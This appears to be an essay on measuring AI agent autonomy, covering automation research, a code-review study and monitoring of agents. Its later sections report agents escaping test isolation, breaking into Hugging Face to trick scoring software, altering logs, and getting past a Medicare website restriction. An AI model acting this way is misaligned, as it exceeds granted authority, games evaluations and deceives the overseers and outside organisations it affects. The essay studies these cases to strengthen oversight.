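The definition of AL4 combines all three meanings of autonomy, although the word "leads" suggests authority. It covers how much of the task AI can complete, how much direction it gets and whether a person supervises. If an employee assigns work with a short prompt and never checks it, that work fits neither AL4, which includes supervision, nor AL5, where AI finds the problem itself. The 26% figure therefore doesn't measure how good the supervision is.

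Anthropic also released figures that relate more directly to oversight. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system reviews the agents' work afterwards, flagging roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, are passed to people.

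Monitoring software that checks an agent's actions beforehand can stop it in time, but oversight, as defined here, requires people who can see what the agent is doing and stop it. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that agents rarely attempt anything harmful, or that the monitor misses much of the harm they attempt.

Anthropic based the index on its own Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge work by AI. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and badly framed questions. That criticism doesn't apply directly to the new index, which uses a different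 method. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic now plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could then check the ratings against the original records.

OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition describes a capability. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

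OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention in the previous six months. This total doesn't distinguish an intervention that supplied an idea the agent lacked, which would suggest limited capability, from one that caught a mistake, which would suggest working oversight. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded, and it calls its measurements preliminary.

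By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. That is about 25 hours of agent activity per working day, more than a researcher could watch live. Researchers can still check the results, and software can monitor the rest.

| Measure | What it records | Closest meaning | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Success on tasks of different lengths in human time | Capability | What people allow, and whether they could step in |
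| The UK institute's self-replication tests | Success at separate skills in a controlled setting | Capability, in parts | Whether an agent would try to escape, and who would notice |
| Length of turns, from Anthropic | Time until Claude finishes, asks or is interrupted | None clearly; it mixes task, speed and trust | Whether the user was watching |
| Automatic approval, from Anthropic | Sessions in which Claude needn't ask | Authority | What Claude had access to, and how much harm it could do |
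| Interruptions, from Anthropic | Turns that users cut short | Oversight, in part | Errors that users missed |
| R&D Automation Index, as Mint describes it | Share of research work at each level of automation | All three, combined | The quality of supervision |
| Research intern, from OpenAI | Success on research tasks, with or without help | Capability | Why people intervened, and what they missed |

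### From a 16-hour horizon to an empty office

Even an AI company can blur these meanings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding as showing that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for 'at least' 16 hours". In fact, METR estimated that the model had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a skilled person at least that long. A manager who took the shorter version literally might reason as follows:

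1. This agent has a 16-hour time horizon.
2. Therefore, it can work for 16 hours by itself.
3. Therefore, our company can leave it unsupervised for 16 hours.

Suppose an insurance company wants to move its customer records to a new database. The job would take a newly hired engineer 16 hours. A manager gives the job to an AI agent at six on Friday evening and plans to check on the agent at ten the next morning.

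The step from 1 to 2 is wrong because the difficulty of a task is not the same as how long the agent works. If the agent works four times as fast as a person, it could finish the task by ten on Friday night. If it worked until morning, it would do as much as a person does in 64 hours, but a single task that takes a person 64 hours would be far beyond its horizon.

Even the original job has only a 50% chance of success, and only if it resembles METR's tasks. Those tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work. For example, an old insurance database may have undocumented oddities that only one employee remembers, and that employee may be unavailable.

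The step from 2 to 3 needs facts about the company. For the time horizon, a failure counts the same whether the agent stops and reports a problem or deletes everything, but the company's customers would certainly notice the difference. Let

- p be the probability that the agent fails,
- d the probability that a failure threatens to do serious damage,
- u the probability that nobody stops it in time,
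- L the cost of the damage.

The expected loss is then p × d × u × L. Suppose p is 0.5, d is 0.1 and L is €200,000. In an empty office, u is 1 and the expected loss is €10,000. If an engineer on duty would stop nine out of ten damaging failures, u is 0.1 and the expected loss falls to €1,000 for the same agent. The time horizon helps the manager estimate p, but not d, u or L.

The company might still be right to let the agent work overnight. If the agent had access only to a copy of the database, for example, a failure would do little harm beyond some lost time. That limit, rather than the agent's 16-hour horizon, would justify the decision.

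### What would measure authority and oversight?

To measure authority, researchers would need a record of what each agent may do without asking, such as spending money, deleting files or contacting customers. It should also show whether software or only an instruction enforces each limit, who can change the limit, and how often the agent has exceeded it. Anthropic's rate of automatic approval partly measures authority, but it counts an agent that can delete a test file the same as one that can delete a customer database.

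In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose reading the code that connects an AI model to its tools and scoring it for impact and oversight. An inspector could find a missing approval step before anyone runs the agent, but couldn't tell from the code whether the engineer who is supposed to give approval is available.

To measure oversight, researchers would need to record times as well as permissions. For each kind of harmful action, they would record how long people take to notice it, how long they then take to stop it, and how soon the harm becomes irreversible. Oversight works only if people can notice and stop the action before that point. Researchers would also have to measure these times at night and at weekends, when fewer people are on duty.

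They would also need to know how much the monitors miss. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes the question of whether a company's agents could cause serious harm without being caught. One way to find out is to plant bad actions and count how many the monitors catch. METR has built a similar prototype test in which agents do side tasks and try to avoid detection. If Anthropic published a catch rate for planted actions, its figure of one blocked decision in 47,000 would be much easier to interpret. Real incidents, such as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, also provide data, but only about harm that somebody discovered.

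*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies track such incidents and how researchers divide their time. If agents did three times as much work and people spent the same number of hours checking it, each piece would get a third as much human attention.

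## Does more capability lead to more authority and less oversight?

A company that buys a more capable machine doesn't have to give it more authority or watch it less closely, but people often do both. Researchers who study factories, power stations and cockpits explained why long before AI agents existed. If they are right, capability, authority and oversight are distinct but causally connected.

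People give more capable machines more authority because approving a machine's work takes time, and after a long run of good results that time seems wasted. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, turned on full automatic approval about twice as often once they had plenty of practice with it. Bradshaw and colleagues' chart of over-trust and under-reliance would support giving a machine more freedom as it proves reliable. As capability grows, oversight can also decline without anyone deciding that it should.

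### Why reliable machines are hard to watch

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automating an industrial plant can make the operator's remaining work more difficult. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

Experiments on vigilance have found that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Industrial plants therefore use automatic alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Some managers make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Operators also watch less carefully when a system has worked well for a long time. The system's reliability therefore weakens oversight, even if the operator has the same display and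 stop button as before.

A good control system can also hide a fault. Suppose a tank springs a small leak and the system opens a valve a little wider to keep the level steady. The operator sees a normal level until the valve is fully open and can no longer compensate. By then the leak may be too large to deal with.

Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator who has spent a long time just monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency doesn't allow for that. The pilots of Air France flight 447 lacked both the practice and the time. Bainbridge also worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work that their successors would never do. Programmers who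 learned to write code before AI could do it may be in a similar position.

Another problem is speed, which had worried Wiener in 1960. Bainbridge points out that a computer may also consider more factors than a person can and apply more accurate criteria. Nobody can check these decisions while the computer is making them, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this task "impossible" because the company may have bought the computer precisely because human judgement wasn't good enough for the job.

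*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) summed up decades of such research as the "automation conundrum": as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators know less about what is going on and are less likely to be able to take over when they need to. The earlier experiment with students and a faultless software agent fits the first of these effects.

Endsley attached a condition. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), an announcement of her article, quotes her as saying that the conundrum will cause trouble in many applications for as long as good performance requires human oversight. A machine that never needs help would escape it. The worst machine to supervise may therefore be one that is good enough to make people stop watching but not good enough to leave alone. Let p be the probability that a machine fails at a task and u the probability that its supervisor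 misses the failure, so that p × u is the rate of uncaught failures. With invented figures:

| Machine | Failures, p | Failures the supervisor misses, u | Uncaught failures in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre, closely watched | 1 in 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Good, barely watched | 1 in 500 | 80% | 16 |
| Excellent, unwatched | 1 in 5,000 | 100% | 2 |

The good machine fails a fifth as often as the mediocre one but causes more harm, because its supervisor is eight times as likely to miss a failure. The excellent machine is the safest of the three, even though nobody watches it. A company that keeps improving its machines might have to go through the good machine's more harmful stage before it reaches the excellent one.

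None of this is inevitable. Endsley recommends better displays and systems that adjust how much they automate to suit the situation. Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator. She writes that if people have to check a computer's decisions, the computer must make them by methods and at a rate people can follow, even when that is less efficient. Aviation shows that such efforts can work. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a paper on automation, reports the researcher Strauch's observation that flying became safer as people learned to deal with Bainbridge's ironies, although nobody had fully solved them.

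These remedies cost money, and the need for them is least obvious when a machine is working well. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) describes myths that influence what armed forces buy, including the beliefs that automation reduces the need for staff and for training. According to the paper, operators in practice have to take on the extra work of monitoring the machine and coordinating with it. An organisation that bought a machine to save on staff is unlikely to have budgeted for that work.

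### Code review at one software company

Software companies have started to face the same problem. Before a programmer's change goes into a company's shared code, a colleague normally reads it and approves it, comments on it or rejects it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this practice at a mid-sized company, using records of 196,212 changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's output within a year with the help of AI.

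The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI's work. AI may not account for the whole increase. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month, and their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5.

| Share of changes that received | Before | By the end |
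|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. If each reviewer could comment on only a fixed number of changes, the share with comments would have fallen from 39% to about 19% (39 × 1.5 / 3.1). It fell to 21%. Reviewers' time therefore seems to have limited careful review, and the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. The median reviewer gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before, which take less time. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and because the total also grew, the number of these changes rose roughly ninefold.

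Reviewers had too many changes to review, whether written by AI or by people, and this explains the decline better than excessive trust in AI does. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI's work were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance.

Studies of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, have mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such traces. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very productive people caused it. Among "fleet operators", whose work showed the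 strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis found any trace of AI.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes that people made with AI went through without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Volume alone doesn't explain this. One would expect reviewers to be more careful with outsiders, so some reviewers in these projects may have trusted the AI or not looked at the changes.

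The company in He and colleagues' study suffered no obvious harm. The share of changes that programmers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of repairs. However, those figures wouldn't reveal a security hole that nobody had found yet, or code that will be hard to maintain. Late in the study, the company began automatically approving some changes after an AI review. Human review had already declined by then, so the loss of oversight came before the company gave the machines more authority.

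The study can't show that better models caused any of this. Three new models came out during the period, but when the researchers tested an invented release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on AI tools, so reviewers elsewhere may face less pressure. Its experience is good evidence that a large volume of machine-made work reduces the attention people give each piece. Either a more capable model or heavy use of a mediocre one can produce that volume.

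### Can institutions hold authority down?

People can refuse to give a capable machine more freedom. Mindell describes cases where engineers limited autonomy, and Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the night shift switched the process to manual whenever the managers weren't there. She also expected substantial human involvement to continue, because automating some tasks costs too much and the public won't accept high-risk systems with no people in them.

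Formal rules can do the same more reliably. Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil treat a system's capability as a ceiling on its permission. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose a scheme in which a robot also has to earn its permission. They work for Wybe Labs, which is promoting the scheme, and their paper has not yet been peer reviewed. But they make a clear case that operators should have to produce more evidence to give a robot more autonomy, because a robot that works unobserved for long periods can do more harm before anyone intervenes. On this view, an operator doesn't automatically need more evidence when a robot becomes more capable but gets no extra freedom.

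Each permission in their scheme covers one robot, one kind of task and one site. A robot permitted to deliver meals in a care home needs separate permission to do so in a private house. Some limits apply however capable the robot is. For instance, it may physically assist people only under live supervision, and it cannot be granted the highest level of autonomy. A robot that stops meeting its conditions drops a level automatically, so the scheme doesn't rely on a busy manager to make an unwelcome decision.

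Eide and Holt propose that a robot should complete at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, before it works with some independence in an institution such as a care home. They acknowledge that they haven't validated these numbers, and 400 hours is too short to establish such a low rate. A robot that really needs 0.75 interventions per 100 hours, three times the limit, would need three in 400 hours on average. But it would still have a chance of e⁻³, or about 5%, of needing none and passing with a perfect record.

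A supervisor who has seen nothing go wrong for weeks may intervene rarely because the robot is good or because, as Bainbridge's point about vigilance suggests, they have stopped paying attention. The scheme rewards the robot in either case. To tell which it is, the operator could plant faults and count how many the supervisor catches, as some researchers propose for AI agents.

Limiting a machine's authority doesn't ensure close oversight either. At He and colleagues' company, people still approved half of all changes without comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code closely and found nothing to say, but others may have approved it without reading it, a risk that Feng and colleagues also recognise. Institutions that want to keep control need to protect the time for review as well as the rule that requires it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put pressure on both.

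### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The tests measured how well the models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and the agents were supposed to work separately in isolated environments. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the isolation, set up an unapproved message board, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems, as well as some of OpenAI's own.

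METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the agents' conduct. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's scoring software worked so that they could trick it.

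A machine can be unable to do its assigned task and still be able to do serious damage. The agents were not capable enough to count as fully autonomous on the task OpenAI had given them. The test had 898 puzzles, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that couldn't do the job by permitted means looked for other means, which they were very capable of using. In the notation used earlier, some of T lay outside C, but the break-in lay inside C.

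Nobody had given the agents permission to break in, so the attack was also outside their authority (A). Some wrote in their reasoning that it was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused. Stricter instructions might have persuaded a few more to refuse, but the agents who carried on were already exceeding their permissions.

The agents' actions were inside M, the actions people can see and stop in time, for only part of the summer. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. They could see some of what was happening and had the power to end it. But by OpenAI's account, the company did not yet understand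 the wider implications for containment, so the staff lacked the knowledge that effective oversight requires.

The break-in, from 11 to 13 July, was outside M. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI's security staff didn't start the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity until 19 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

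OpenAI has software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, which it used on many training runs but not on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, early enough for people to act, so speed was not the main reason for the failure. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the software knowing what the agents had done. The METR investigators didn't assess the company's safeguards or check its report.

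Greenblatt reports that the agents also altered some logs of what they had done but, as far as the investigators could see, not the transcripts that the investigation relied on. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people, and were mostly trying to make their cheating look legitimate to the scoring software. But a person who later read an altered log would still be misled. Bainbridge's operators lose track of a machine through boredom and lack of practice, whereas here capable machines threatened oversight through their own actions, as some AI-risk writers had predicted.

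The break-in is a counterexample to the claim that people are always directing a machine while it works. Mindell's wrapper of human control was in place throughout, in the broad sense. OpenAI's staff had built the models, chosen the test, reduced the safeguards and paid for the computers, and many of them were at work that week, but none of this stopped the agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts control as lost only if regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI had not lost control in that sense, because it began shutting down the tests on the day it started investigating.

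### The Medicare portal

A less dramatic case had already happened in June, unnoticed. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to find information online about public spending on medicine. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that on 18 June a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked the agent from some of the information it requested. The agent got around the restriction and reached files that weren't public. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, it saw aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

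This agent had a harmless assignment and permission to look things up, so the case was much closer to ordinary use than the hacking test was. The case also shows that A depends on more than one party. OpenAI could let its agent search the web, but only the Australian government could let anyone into the closed part of its website. OpenAI acknowledged that its models "took actions we did not intend".

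Both organisations had people responsible for the systems involved, but OpenAI did not discover the entry until 11 August, 54 days later, and the Australian government missed it too. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will examine why the government missed it. OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell the government, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", and sent its notice to a public mailbox. A less capable agent would not have prevented this second delay, because people failed to report something they already knew.

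| Action | In C: could the agents do it? | In A: did they have permission? | In M: could people see it and stop it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a message board, May and June | Yes | No | In part; some staff saw signs of it but didn't grasp what they meant |
| Breaking into Hugging Face, July | Yes | No | No; OpenAI investigated only afterwards |
| Entering the closed part of the Medicare website, June | Yes | No | No; OpenAI found out 54 days later |

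All three actions were within the agents' capability (C) but outside their authority (A). They are weak evidence of how often agents behave this way, because companies and journalists report the cases that go wrong. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests, so the problem isn't confined to one company. The behavior also depends heavily on the conditions. OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its public product, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

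### Taking permission back

OpenAI responded by letting its models do less. In August it paused reward-based training for the latest models it planned to release and locked away the model mainly responsible for the break-in. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its report on 26 August, but the company restarted it two days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

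Another agent got past limits on internet access on 20 September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

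These decisions mainly reduced authority. The models kept everything they had learned, and OpenAI could let them act again whenever it chose. But a pause in training also delays new capabilities, and a model can't do much without its tools, so capability (C) shrinks too while these measures last. This helps because the July agents had ignored the limits on what they were permitted to do.

The pauses are the best recent evidence that an institution can reduce a machine's authority while its capability stays high. OpenAI accepted what it called "significant cost and delays to frontier research". But it had given its agents more opportunity to act than it could supervise, and it paused only after they had broken into other organisations' systems. So the pauses don't show that companies will hold back before an incident, or for long afterwards.

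On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now also expects them to pause the activity when the most severe kind of alert sounds, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on continuing the activity, much as Eide and Holt want for robots, and it helps most when staff don't yet understand what they are seeing.

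In the longer term, OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and a software test is much easier to stop than a plane in the air. An automatic system could also react faster than a person who has 30 minutes to decide. But like the alarms in Bainbridge's plants, it might fail silently, and the people responsible for noticing would have had little to do since it last worked.
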